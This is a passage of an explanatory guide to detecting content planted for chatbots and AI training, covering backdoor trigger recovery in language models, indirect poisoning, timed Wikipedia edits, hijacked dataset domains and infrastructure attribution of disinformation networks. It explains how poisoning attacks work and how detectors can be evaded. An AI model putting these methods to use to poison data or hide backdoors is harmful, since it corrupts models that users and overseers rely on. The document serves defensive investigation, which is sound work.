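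The method worked for 18 of the 22 chatbots. Ten of them gave details that the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, so a page can reach a chatbot through a search engine even if the chatbot's own crawler never visits. These results concern live retrieval, but Seiden and colleagues suggest that a longer study could use the same method to trace training data.

The researchers' tokens were ordinary names, words and numbers, and only the combination was unique to a crawler, so a search for odd-looking strings would have missed them. Ordinary words also caused false matches. The server gave the name "John" to two different visitors, "Port" matched inside "West Port", and a chatbot could mention 2024 because its training data ended in that year. They discarded such cases and required at least two matching tokens before linking a chatbot to a crawler.

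Requiring two tokens matters because each site had many visitors. The smallest pool of values had 4,761 entries, so a chatbot guessing at random from it would have a 1 in 4,761 chance of matching what a particular visitor saw. But the average site had 592 distinct visitors, so the chance of matching at least one of them is about 12%. The chance that two guesses both match the same visitor is about 1 in 38,000. Similarly, a search for triggers among billions of strings should be expected to turn up coincidences that would be remarkable for one string chosen in advance.

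An owner who marks a single site to see who scrapes it is publishing organic content. The 20 research sites are harder to classify. One team ran them all without disclosing this on the sites and wanted chatbots to repeat the sites' claims, so the sites arguably met the definition of planted content until the team published its paper. An investigator who found them would have been right to suspect coordination but could not have told from the text that the purpose was harmless. A better clue was on the laboratory's website, where the researchers had placed hidden links to all 20 sites.

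### Recovering a trigger from the model

An investigator who has a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can recover a likely trigger from the model and then search a snapshot for it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for recovering such triggers. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the documents that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce memorised text, extracts suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's normal behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), reports that such prompting can often recover a full poisoning example, including the trigger.

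*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result could be as low as about 4. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs. The scanner also needs the model's files, which excludes most commercial chatbots.

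The scanner may return only part of a trigger. Microsoft found that fragments often set off a backdoor too, and that in some models a single token was enough. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, by contrast, rarely reacted to similar-looking strings. An investigator should therefore search the snapshot for pieces of a recovered string as well as for the whole.

Another method looks for triggers in a model's weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that the weights of a fine-tuned model often reveal one of the trigger's tokens as the top candidate among tens of thousands. However, an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The experiments also concern backdoors from fine-tuning, while planted web pages usually enter a model earlier, in pretraining.

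These methods are much weaker when the trigger is not a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that reacts to a user's obsession with Harry Potter. It also reports a test of whether the model leaks its training examples, which Microsoft's scanner depends on. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as the idea that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

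A string that makes a model misbehave may be a jailbreak rather than a planted trigger. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and they exist even in models that nobody has poisoned. The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some methods can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A search for the trigger is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. If the recovered string occurs nowhere in the snapshots, it may well be a jailbreak.

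Software can also look for triggers in the text that people send to a model. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested a gibberish scanner that caught 70% of prompts in which look-alike characters replaced normal letters, but only 4–6% of those with an inserted word. These were short prompts for image generators, so the rates for web pages could be quite different.

### Planted content without a rare string

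A backdoor can use an ordinary string as its trigger. Hu and colleagues also tested a string that occurs naturally in routine computer work. With the same share of poisoned text, it worked on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. An investigator looking only for odd characters would have missed the more effective trigger.

Planted claims about people, companies or wars need no trigger. Someone who wants chatbots to praise a brand wants the praise to appear whenever a customer asks, not only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Graf and colleagues tested claims of this kind, for example that Citroën makes better cars than Renault or that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus. When such text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favored the promoted side in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Later fine-tuning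 removed most of the effect. The brand names occur on a huge number of ordinary pages, so counting them would not reveal the planted text. Quality filters did not single out the planted comments either. They kept 5.5% of the planted comments and 7.2% of natural ones, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

The best-documented campaigns, such as the Pravda network, spread claims, which don't require rare strings. The absence of a rare string is therefore very weak evidence that a page is organic.

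In indirect poisoning, the secret trigger does not appear in the training text. Bouaziz and colleagues taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although the poisoned documents shared no sequence of tokens with either. Those documents made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers present the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained a model on their data. A model not trained on the dataset would place a given secret token among its 20 most likely predictions only about once in 2,500 tries, so several hits are strong evidence that a model was trained on it.

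Searching a snapshot for the secret prompt would find nothing. Graf and colleagues describe this kind of poisoned text as benign-looking, but it may not read like normal prose, because Bouaziz and colleagues selected it for its effect on the model in training, not for fluency. They also inserted the same passages more than once, so a filter for odd or repeated text might still catch some of them. However, in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that poisoned data from a different attack survived all 11 of the data-level defences they tested, and they recommend examining the trained model as well.

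## Bursts of publication before crawls and snapshots

A campaign that spreads ordinary-looking claims leaves no rare string to search for, but its pages still have dates. Timing could matter because a false sentence that is on a page when the crawler arrives stays in the snapshot, even if someone deletes it from the live page ten minutes later. A publisher who knows the schedule could therefore post mostly in the days or minutes before each snapshot, and an investigator could look for the resulting burst.

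Good timing matters more when the person planting the content doesn't control the page. The operator of the Pravda sites can leave an article online for years at almost no cost, which gives crawlers many chances to find it. Someone who adds a false sentence to an encyclopedia may have only a few minutes before an editor removes it.

### Predictable snapshots of Wikipedia

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could use those few minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, which AI developers download. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each copy took nearly a day, so an attacker also had to predict when the copying program would reach a particular article.

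Several copies of the program ran at the same time, each working through its share of the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. An article copied five hours into one snapshot would therefore be copied about five hours into the next. The snapshots did not record these times, but the researchers could infer them from the public edit history. If a snapshot contained an edit made at 14:05 but not one made at 14:40, the program had copied the article between those times. Many articles go days without an edit, so the researchers narrowed the interval with edits to neighbouring articles in the queue. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were correct to within about 30 minutes.

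A malicious edit must be made before the article is copied into the snapshot, but the earlier it is made, the more time editors have to undo it. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers used 18 months of edits to measure how quickly editors undo bad changes. They calculated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English articles would have entered the snapshot. Across 35 other language editions, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates are cautious about when articles are copied, but they ignore Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its account blocks, so nobody could have altered that share of the whole encyclopedia.

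The attack matters less for language models than it once did. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 model, but Graf and colleagues put its share of the documents in one modern training corpus at 0.067%.

In January 2026 Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, stopped making its mid-month snapshot and introduced a new kind of export. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker, records both changes and does not describe them as a defence against poisoning. The new exports draw on a table that Wikimedia updates once a day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), so an article's place in the old queue probably no longer determines when an edit has to be live to be included. The date is still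 predictable, because Wikimedia Phabricator lists the exports for the 1st of the month. The older system still produces a file of article texts, and the original method may work on that.

Carlini and colleagues recommended copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimated that a day's delay would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

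An investigator can look for this attack in the edit history. In a 30-day cycle, the hour before the program copies an article is one hour in 720. Suppose an account has made five edits that editors later undid, and two of those edits fall in that hour. If the edits came at random times, this would happen to about one such account in 50,000. Wikipedia has so many accounts that a few will match by chance. Several edits made in one sitting should count as one.

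### Expired domains in dataset lists

The second attack in the same study works after a dataset has been compiled. Some image datasets list only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the same address. The buyer has no reason to publish before a particular date, because everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive the new image.

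In August 2022, 0.71% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M were on expired domains, as were 6.48% of those in PubFig, a much older list of celebrity photographs. COYO-700M came out that same month, and 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year.

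A much smaller share can be enough. The researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the total. The model then gave the attacker's chosen label to 60% of the target images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the lists, they bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

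"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search for cases where someone had already bought expired domains and replaced the images a dataset links to. The search looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain with more than ten images had a new owner and visibly different images. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A check of a few thousand domains with changed images in LAION-400M found nothing malicious.

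Changed images alone would have been almost useless as a signature. Within months of LAION-400M's release, at least one image had changed on 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains. Even if every hijacked domain had a changed image, finding one would be at most about 1.4 times as likely on a hijacked domain as on any other.

Six of the datasets have since added hashes, short codes computed from each image, so that a download program can reject any file that differs from the original. Many users skip the check because it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in the smaller dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Common Crawl's archives store the pages themselves, so later changes to a page don't affect the archived copy.

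### Four dates for one page

To test for a burst, an investigator needs to know when pages appeared. At least four dates are available, and they measure different things.

| Date | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the domain | Domain registry | The site may have moved from another domain |
| Claimed publication | The page or its sitemap | The publisher can enter any date |
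| First capture | A crawl archive | The crawler may come months late |
| Last change | The web server | The server may give the time of the request |

The registration date can conflict with the claimed dates of the articles. One site in the Russian operation Doppelgänger, rrn.so, carries articles dated from March 2022, as DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) reports. But the operation registered the site's predecessor, rrn.world, only in June 2022. The operators may have backdated the articles or moved them from a still older site, and the dates alone don't show which. (Registration records can also link sites to each other, which is a separate use.)

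WordPress, a widely used publishing program, lets an author give a post any publication date, but it numbers posts in the order they were created. A post with a high number and an old date was therefore probably backdated or imported from another site.

A page's first capture shows only that the page existed by then. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model each Common Crawl snapshot as a partial sample of a changing web. They estimate that about 40% of the domains in the sampled population form a stable core that appears in every crawl, while the rest come and go. Even on a core domain, the crawler may miss a particular page. If a page has a one-in-four chance of capture in each monthly crawl, its first capture takes four crawls on average, and there is an 18% chance that the first six all miss it.

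The date of last change is the most misleading of the four for this purpose. Some servers send it in a field called Last-Modified, but Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found it in only about 17% of responses. Among 7.4 million pages that had this field and that the crawler fetched on two days in September 2023, the supposed last change was in the same second as the fetch for 53% and within three seconds for 70%. The servers had assembled these pages on request and stamped them with the current time. An investigator who trusted the field would therefore find a large burst at the time of the crawl on ordinary sites across the web.

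A page should have appeared at its current address between the date its domain was registered and the date the crawler first captured it. If the page's claimed publication date falls outside that interval, the investigator needs to find out why before using that date in a count.

### Testing for a burst

An investigator might check whether a site publishes more in the week before each Common Crawl snapshot. Common Crawl reports that its crawler ran from 8 to 21 May 2026 (*May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and from 7 to 25 July. Crawls happen about once a month but don't start on a fixed day, so an outsider can predict the next start date only roughly. The week before a crawl is nearly a quarter of the cycle, so many pages will fall in it by chance.

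The investigator should choose the length of the window before looking at the data. Seven days is convenient because every window then contains each weekday once. The investigator then counts the pages published in these windows over a year and compares the total with the number expected from the site's other weeks. The count has to use publication dates, ideally checked against the other dates. First-capture dates would always show a burst during crawls, because the archive captures pages only then.

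In an invented example, a site normally publishes 35 pages a week, so twelve one-week windows should contain 420 pages, but they contain 510. If pages arrive independently of each other, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation is therefore √420, or about 20.5, and the excess of 90 pages is 4.4 standard deviations. An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times.

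But many publishers work in batches. If this site always uploads nine pages at a time, the 420 expected pages come from only about 47 independent decisions to publish. The variance of the count is then nine times the mean, and the standard deviation rises to √(9 × 420), or about 61.5. The same 90 extra pages are now only 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. In general, the number of standard deviations is

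(observed − expected) / √(φ × expected),

where φ is the variance divided by the mean. It equals 1 for independent pages and 9 for batches of nine. If batch sizes vary, φ is larger than the average batch, because the biggest batches add most to the variance. An investigator can estimate φ from the weeks outside the windows. If those weeks have a mean of 35 pages and a variance of 315, φ is 9.

The investigator can then repeat the count with all the snapshot dates shifted one day later, then two days, and so on through a full cycle of about 30 days. If the site times its publishing to the crawls, the true dates should give a higher total than nearly all the shifted ones. With only 30 possible positions, however, the true dates would rank first by chance about once in 30 tries. Moving each snapshot date by its own random number of days allows thousands of comparisons and so gives a more precise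 answer.

If an investigator tests 1,000 ordinary sites this way, about 50 should pass a 5% threshold by chance. Trying several window lengths, or the schedules of several datasets, adds more false alarms.

### Bursts with other causes

A small excess in every window is better evidence that publication was timed to the crawls than a large excess in one. If all 90 extra pages in the example appeared in the same week, they count as one event, which may have nothing to do with the crawl.

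Elections and breaking news make many sites publish more at once. The best check is to count pages on unrelated sites that cover the same subject. If they show the same rise in the same week, the news is enough to explain the burst. This comparison does not help with a site launch. The owner may upload hundreds of pages in a day so the site doesn't open empty. Because a site launches only once, the investigator can leave out its first weeks and see whether the pattern continues.

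Moving a site to new addresses can make old pages look new. When Common Crawl rebuilt its own website in 2023, it redirected many old addresses to new ones. *Introducing the Host Index* (Common Crawl, 2025) shows the resulting spike of redirects, which took a couple of months to work through the crawls. A single move can therefore look like a long period of activity in the archive.

Covert networks also act suddenly for reasons unrelated to crawls. The security company Recorded Future (2024) reports that CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that it considers likely to be aligned with the Russian government, registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May 2024. The company had published its first report on the network on 9 May. The operators were probably responding to that exposure, although the dates might have matched a crawl schedule just as closely. The burst is good evidence that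 the sites were coordinated, but not that they were timed to reach AI systems.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Changes in the crawler can also increase captures. They may explain part of the growth that DFRLab reported in its April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, from 37 English-language Pravda pages to about 40,000 in a year.

The site's sitemap is part of the explanation, because it lets crawlers find articles without following links. The addresses in it show that the site had been growing since 2023, well before the sharp rise in captures, and that the number of articles grew much faster than the number in the archive. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl started to fetch more of the articles in November 2024 because its crawler had begun to treat the domain as more valuable.

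This fits how Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl described the crawler's choice of pages, in a public forum reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The crawler collects addresses from earlier crawls, a small preliminary crawl and sitemaps. It limits how many it takes from each site, and the limit depends on how well other sites link to that site. Each address also gets a score, which rises with the time since the last fetch and gets a boost if the crawler has never seen the page. A site that gains links can therefore gain captures without publishing more.

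The limit can also hide a burst. Suppose the crawler takes at most 5,000 pages from a site in each crawl. If the site's output rises from 10,000 to 20,000 pages a month, the crawler may still capture only 5,000.

Common Crawl's own website shows a similar effect without any covert purpose. Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler retained few of the site's pages in 2020 and many more later because the site had become more popular. It also warns against treating the number of pages in one crawl as the size of a site, since the crawler revisits unchanged pages less and less often. Common Crawl notes in its statistics that monthly totals across the whole archive vary with the supply of addresses, the rules for revisiting pages and technical problems.

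An investigator can partly account for changes in crawling by using Common Crawl's Host Index, which lists each site's rank and its number of successful fetches, redirects and missing pages in every crawl it covers. Suppose captures of a suspicious site rise tenfold over a year. If captures of ordinary sites that gained a similar rank also rose tenfold, the crawler is probably responsible. If they only doubled, the suspicious site may have published more or made its pages easier to find. Its sitemap can help distinguish these two explanations, although Common Crawl cautions that only some sitemaps are accurate.

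Even a successful capture may contain nothing useful. The archived Glassbridge pages that DFRLab checked were empty because their articles load through JavaScript, so publishing just before a crawl would not have gotten the articles captured. An investigator should open a sample of captures and confirm that they contain articles before counting them.

DFRLab did not compare the dates of Pravda articles with crawl dates, so the growth in captures is not evidence that the operators followed a crawl schedule.

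### No documented campaign timed to a crawl

None of the investigations described here documents a campaign that timed its publishing to a crawl or snapshot, but they don't rule one out, because none reports a test like the one above on a covert network. Carlini and colleagues searched for hijacked image domains, and that search would not reveal a burst of articles or Wikipedia edits.

Most operators have little reason to time their publication to the crawls. A network with its own sites can leave its articles online, and a chatbot that reads live pages does not depend on a snapshot. Even the attackers that Graf and colleagues imagine, who post comments on other people's sites, don't know which pages a crawler will visit, so they rely on volume. They would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set.

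If planted sites rarely time their articles to crawls, a burst of articles before a crawl is about as likely on an organic site as on a planted one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Timing should be more informative on Wikipedia and other sites where moderators soon remove bad text, because attackers gain most there from timing their additions. Comparing versions of a page can reveal these short-lived additions, but only if an archive or edit history has kept a version that contains them.

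## Shared hosting, registration and site code

Publication dates can show that a group of pages appeared together, but they rarely show who is behind them. Records of a site's technical setup are more useful for identifying the operator. To put a site online, an operator has to register a domain name, rent space on a server and obtain a certificate, and most operators add code from an analytics or advertising company. Each step leaves an infrastructure trace, a technical detail that may link the site to others. Other companies hold many of these records, so the operator cannot delete them.

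### Where to find the traces

An investigator who wants to find other sites run by the operator of a suspicious site can start with the domain's registration record, which anyone can request through the lookup services WHOIS and RDAP. The record gives the registration date and the registrar (the company that sold the name), and sometimes the buyer's name, email address and country. Buyers enter their own details and may lie, but people who register many sites tend to reuse an email address, and commercial databases can list the other domains registered with it.

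The record also lists the domain's name servers, which supply browsers with the site's numerical address. Most owners keep their registrar's or host's default name servers, so thousands of unrelated domains share them.

Sites move between servers, but passive DNS databases store past DNS responses. They can show that two domains pointed to the same address in 2014, even if neither does today. An address also belongs to a hosting network, a large block of addresses controlled by one company. If two sites share only a network, their operators may simply have chosen the same company.

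Certificates let a browser encrypt its connection to a site. Chrome and other major browsers generally accept a certificate only if it appears in logs that anyone can search. One certificate can cover several domains, and its log entry then lists them all, with a date.

A page's code may contain account numbers. In an older Google Analytics ID such as UA-12345678-1, the long number identifies the customer's account, so IDs that differ only in the last number belong to the same customer. The newer IDs, which start with G, do not identify the account. An ID from AdSense, Google's advertising service for websites, identifies the account that receives the ad income.

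The investigator can also check whether the sites use the same page template, have sitemaps with the same unusual structure, or fetch articles through the same programming interface (a server address that supplies content to the page's scripts). On many WordPress sites, such an interface also lists the authors' usernames.

Unrelated sites can share all of these traces for ordinary reasons.

| Trace | Ordinary reason for sharing it |
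|---|---|
| Registration email address | A web designer registered domains for several clients |
| Name servers | The sites use the same registrar or host |
| Server address | A cheap host puts many customers on one machine |
| Certificate | A host covers several customers with one certificate |
| Analytics or advertising code | An agency or advertising partner manages the sites |
| Template, sitemap or interface | The sites run the same commercial software |

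### What a shared trace is worth

The fewer sites have a trace, the better it is as evidence of a common operator. The likelihood ratio for a common operator is

P(second site has the trace | same operator) / P(second site has it | different operators).

If a hosting company serves 5% of all sites, an unrelated site has a 5% chance of using it too. Even if the operator puts every site there, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.05, or 20. If an analytics code appears on only 12 of 10 million sites, the chance that an unrelated site has it is about one in a million, so the ratio could be close to a million.

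Say the odds that two sites have the same operator are 1 to 100 before the investigator looks at any traces. The shared host raises them to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. The shared code raises them to more than 8,000 to 1.

Unrelated sites can share a code because someone copied a page with the code still in it, or because an outside company inserted its own code on both. The second figure leaves out these cases and allows only for coincidence. If one in 1,000 pairs of unrelated suspicious sites shares a code for either reason, the ratio falls to 1,000 and the odds to 10 to 1. Once an investigator has ruled out both explanations, a rare code is close to proof of common control.

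Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, measured how often sites share such codes. They tried to visit 962,000 popular sites in April 2021 and found 71,745 AdSense codes. About 88% of the codes appeared on a single site, and only 340 appeared on more than ten. Some of the shared codes belonged to intermediaries, companies that help people earn money from their sites. Blogger, Google's blogging service, had a code that appeared on more than 364,000 sites.

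After setting such intermediaries aside, the researchers grouped sites by their shared codes and checked many groups by hand. They confirmed that each of 112 groups, containing more than 1,280 sites in total, belonged to a single organisation. The examples they describe are ordinary businesses. One group consisted of 73 Australian news sites that name their publisher in the footer, and another of 111 sites belonging to an American radio company. The researchers also traced more than 140 sites of singers and bands to Warner Music Group.

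A shared code can prove common control and still be almost no evidence that the content is planted, because honest newspaper chains have the same practical reasons as covert networks to use one account for all their sites. The counts by Papadogiannakis and colleagues imply that roughly a quarter of sites with an AdSense code share it with another site. Among sites with an AdSense code, the likelihood ratio of a shared code for planting could therefore not exceed about 4, even if every planted site shared its code. If the comparison is only with publishers who run several sites, the ratio is probably close to 1.

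### The Pravda sites and TigerWeb

The link between the Pravda sites and TigerWeb, a Crimean IT firm, rests mainly on old records. DFRLab and CheckFirst found the firm's logo on archived pages of crimea-news.com and sochi-news.com, two of the early local portals. Passive DNS records show that TigerWeb's website shared an IP address with another portal in 2015. They also show that crimea-news.com shared an address with a portal for the Ukrainian region of Volyn from 2013 to 2016. That address ends in 277 in the published caption, which must be a typing error because the highest possible value is 255. Portals for Vladivostok and Yaroslavl used the same Google Analytics account.

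These traces, together with the AdSense code that TigerWeb's own website shared with fourteen news sites, make it very likely that the firm built the early portals. It is less clear whether it ran them for itself. A web agency that built portals for a client could leave most of the same traces, and DFRLab found a review on a Russian ratings site, in the name of crimea-news.com, thanking TigerWeb for making a news aggregator to order. The AdSense code counts against this explanation, because advertising income from all fourteen sites would have gone to one account. So does the personal blog of the firm's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, which documents his part in creating a Crimean news aggregator in 2011.

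The connection between these early portals and the later Pravda sites has less support. DFRLab reports that both generations fetch their articles through the same internal interface, with the same address format and parameters. This is strong evidence if no other sites use that interface, but DFRLab does not report how many do. VIGINUM, which had identified the same firm a year earlier, also found the same Gmail address in the archived records of several sites in the network.

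One of the newer traces, an address shared by sites for Moldova, Estonia, Georgia and Armenia, adds little because it belongs to Cloudflare, a delivery network. The public sees the network's address instead of the site's own, and many unrelated customers can have the same one. The registration dates are more informative, because someone registered similarly named domains for Moldova and the three Baltic states on a single day, 26 April 2024. DFRLab also scanned addresses belonging to the Russian host REG.RU and found four certificates in TigerWeb's name. These show where the firm had servers, but DFRLab does not report finding any Pravda sites on those servers.

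None of these traces shows who directs the network. DFRLab reports that Shevchenko has worked for a state-owned company in Crimea and that TigerWeb has had clients with ties to the Russian-backed authorities there. Officials could have directed the network through these connections, but the connections are not evidence that they gave any instructions.

### CopyCop

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes at least 200 new sites to the CopyCop network, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany that the company had reported earlier that year. The company made this attribution even though researchers had already exposed CopyCop several times, giving its operators good reason to hide their traces.

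Thirty-five of the new sites have American-sounding names such as silvercity.news, and the operators registered them all on 29 January 2025. Most are behind Cloudflare, but Recorded Future judges that they almost certainly share a single server address at the American host Linode. Recorded Future does not explain how it found the address, but it links to a scan by Censys, a service that contacts addresses across the internet and records the responses. Such a scan can reveal a server hidden behind Cloudflare if the server presents a certificate for one of its sites.

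The same address also served part of truefact.news, the website of an invented fact-checking organisation. Its section for German readers was on an address in Russia. Recorded Future believes this second address hosts personal projects of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, as well as older CopyCop sites. The American sites are thus connected to Dougan through two shared addresses and one shared domain. This argument works only if each address had a single customer, which is plausible for a small rented server but not for cheap shared hosting. The content of truefact.news independently supports the argument, because two of the site's French sections at first mirrored sites that CopyCop had used during the 2024 French elections.

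The operators registered at least 141 sites for France between February and June 2025, using at least 43 throwaway email addresses. With an average of about three sites per address, a search for any one address would have uncovered only a small part of the network. They were less careful with hosting, as Recorded Future lists only seven server addresses for the French sites.

Certificate logs also contain compound names such as actualitespourtous.fr.expressactus.fr, which join the domains of two CopyCop sites. Recorded Future thinks the operators set up these mirrors to survive takedowns. But cPanel, a popular control panel for web hosting, may have created the names automatically, as it can when a customer adds a second domain to an account. If so, the names are better evidence of a common operator than a shared address is, because both domains must have been in one customer's account.

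The server and registration records would not distinguish CopyCop from a commercial network. When Recorded Future published its report, only six of the 35 American sites had carried the network's own fabricated stories or attracted mentions on social media. The other 29 were republishing other outlets' news, probably rewritten by a language model, since some articles still contained the model's remarks about the task. The evidence of planting comes from forged documents, a site that impersonates the broadcaster France Télévisions, and findings by the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury that connect Dougan to Russian military intelligence. According to Recorded Future, Dougan also said in January 2025 that poisoning language models was an aim, which is unusually direct evidence that the network targets AI systems.

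Given this evidence about the operator, Recorded Future could use the traces to attribute the 29 quiet sites before anyone had used them for a fabricated story. The traces also led it to partiroyaliste.fr, the website of a supposed French royalist party. This site is on the same servers but has no AI-written articles. Recorded Future found no mention of it anywhere else, could not determine its purpose, and rates its link to CopyCop as only "likely".

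### A Cambodian network run for money

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) examines 39 websites that pose as American news outlets. At least 500 Facebook pages send readers to them, often with hostile posts about Muslims and immigrants. The pages present themselves as small newsrooms in places such as Seattle and New York.

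Only eight of the 39 domains had a public location in their registration records, and all eight were in Cambodia's Siem Reap province. If these eight are a random sample, up to about 30% of the network could be registered elsewhere, since at that share all eight would be in Siem Reap about one time in twenty. Other evidence also points to Cambodia. Author accounts on the 29 WordPress sites mostly have names typical of Khmer speakers. Facebook discloses administrators' locations for 119 of the pages, and 56 of these have at least one administrator in Cambodia. The Facebook data is especially valuable because a website owner can enter any location in a registration form.

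Like CopyCop's sites, these claim to be American, conceal where they come from, and are new, with all 33 available registration dates falling between December 2025 and October 2026. However, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate concludes that the operators publish hateful content to attract clicks and earn AdSense income. Unless someone else is directing them, the content is organic in the sense used here, although it is deceptive and often false. Server records could not have settled whether it was planted, because a covert campaign might also carry advertising. The owner of the Metric Media sites, by contrast, is known, but it is unclear whether their content is planted.

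### Classifiers built on infrastructure

Several research teams have trained programs to recognise untrustworthy news sites without analysing the text of their articles. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 33 features of a site's domain, certificate and hosting, using about 550 disinformation sites, 550 genuine news sites and 550 other sites. Given a random disinformation site and a random site from the other two groups, the model ranked the disinformation site as more suspicious about 95% of the time.

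Hounsel and colleagues then ran the model for five days on 1.3 million sites from live feeds. They checked 100 of the sites it had labelled as disinformation, and only five of the labels were correct. One reason is that disinformation is far rarer among ordinary sites than in the training data. The model may also have learned to recognise abandoned sites, because all the genuine news sites in the training data were still online but only about a third of the disinformation sites were. They did find two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported, and they considered the precision good enough for a tool that passes its results to human reviewers.

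Domain features contributed most to the model's accuracy and certificates contributed little. One reason may be that some certificates with long lists of domains belonged to news companies with many titles, while others belonged to cheap hosts that put unrelated customers on one certificate. Adding a feature based on Google Analytics codes did not improve accuracy, possibly because honest publishers share codes about as often as dishonest ones.

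*FNDaaS* (Papadopoulos, Markatos and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system, trained on 637 fake and 1,183 real news sites. More than 91% of the sites it flagged were fake (precision), and it found more than 91% of the fake sites (recall). On sites that fact-checkers had newly labelled in November 2022, accuracy was between 77% and 92%. The precision depends on the share of fake sites in the collection, which was 35%. At that share, 91% precision implies a likelihood ratio of about 19 for a positive result. If only 1% of news sites were fake, about 16% of the flagged sites would be fake.

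The studies disagree about which features matter. Papadopoulos and Markatos found that most fake news domains are very young. Couto and colleagues, as summarised in *Finding Fake News Websites in the Wild* (2024), found the same in Brazil, and also found that fake news sites there are more often hosted abroad. Hounsel and colleagues found the server's country of little use in their mostly American sample. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of 2,672 low-credibility domains, reports a median age of 14 years and concludes that age is not a strong signal. The median cannot support that conclusion on its own, because the dataset has no trustworthy sites for comparison. The dataset also draws partly on old lists, so its domains have had time to age.

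Advertising is also a weak signal. According to *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites*, 62.7% of misinformation sites rely on it, compared with 34.9% of mainstream sites.

All of these error rates are for false or unprofessional news rather than planted content. Hounsel and colleagues' definition covers some satire and would include the Cambodian sites, but it would exclude a planted article on a well-run site. Nobody has yet published comparable error rates for planted content. They would probably be higher, because few cases are known and each network is run differently.

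### Missing and misleading traces

Investigators can learn far less from registration records than they could before 2018, when the EU's data protection law took effect. Most registrars now hide the personal details of private buyers, and many also offer privacy services that replace the buyer's details with the registrar's. In the Cambodian case, 31 of 39 records gave no location. Someone who registers a blog from home has good reasons to want this privacy, so a hidden name is barely suspicious.

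Templates cause the opposite problem by making unrelated sites look connected. Several pages of truefact.news still had the masthead "The World Times", which comes with a commercial WordPress template called Zeen News. Any buyer who forgets to change the masthead will have the same one, so an investigator who searched for it would also find abandoned test pages and unfinished blogs. The leftover masthead does suggest that nobody put much care into the supposed newsroom.

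Advertising codes can make unrelated sites look connected because publishers sometimes let other sites use theirs. Every site that sells advertising through automated auctions is supposed to publish a file called ads.txt, which lists its authorised sellers and its account number with each. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, describe how a disreputable site can pay a respectable one to use its account, a practice the industry calls dark pooling. Advertisers then believe they are buying space on the respectable site.

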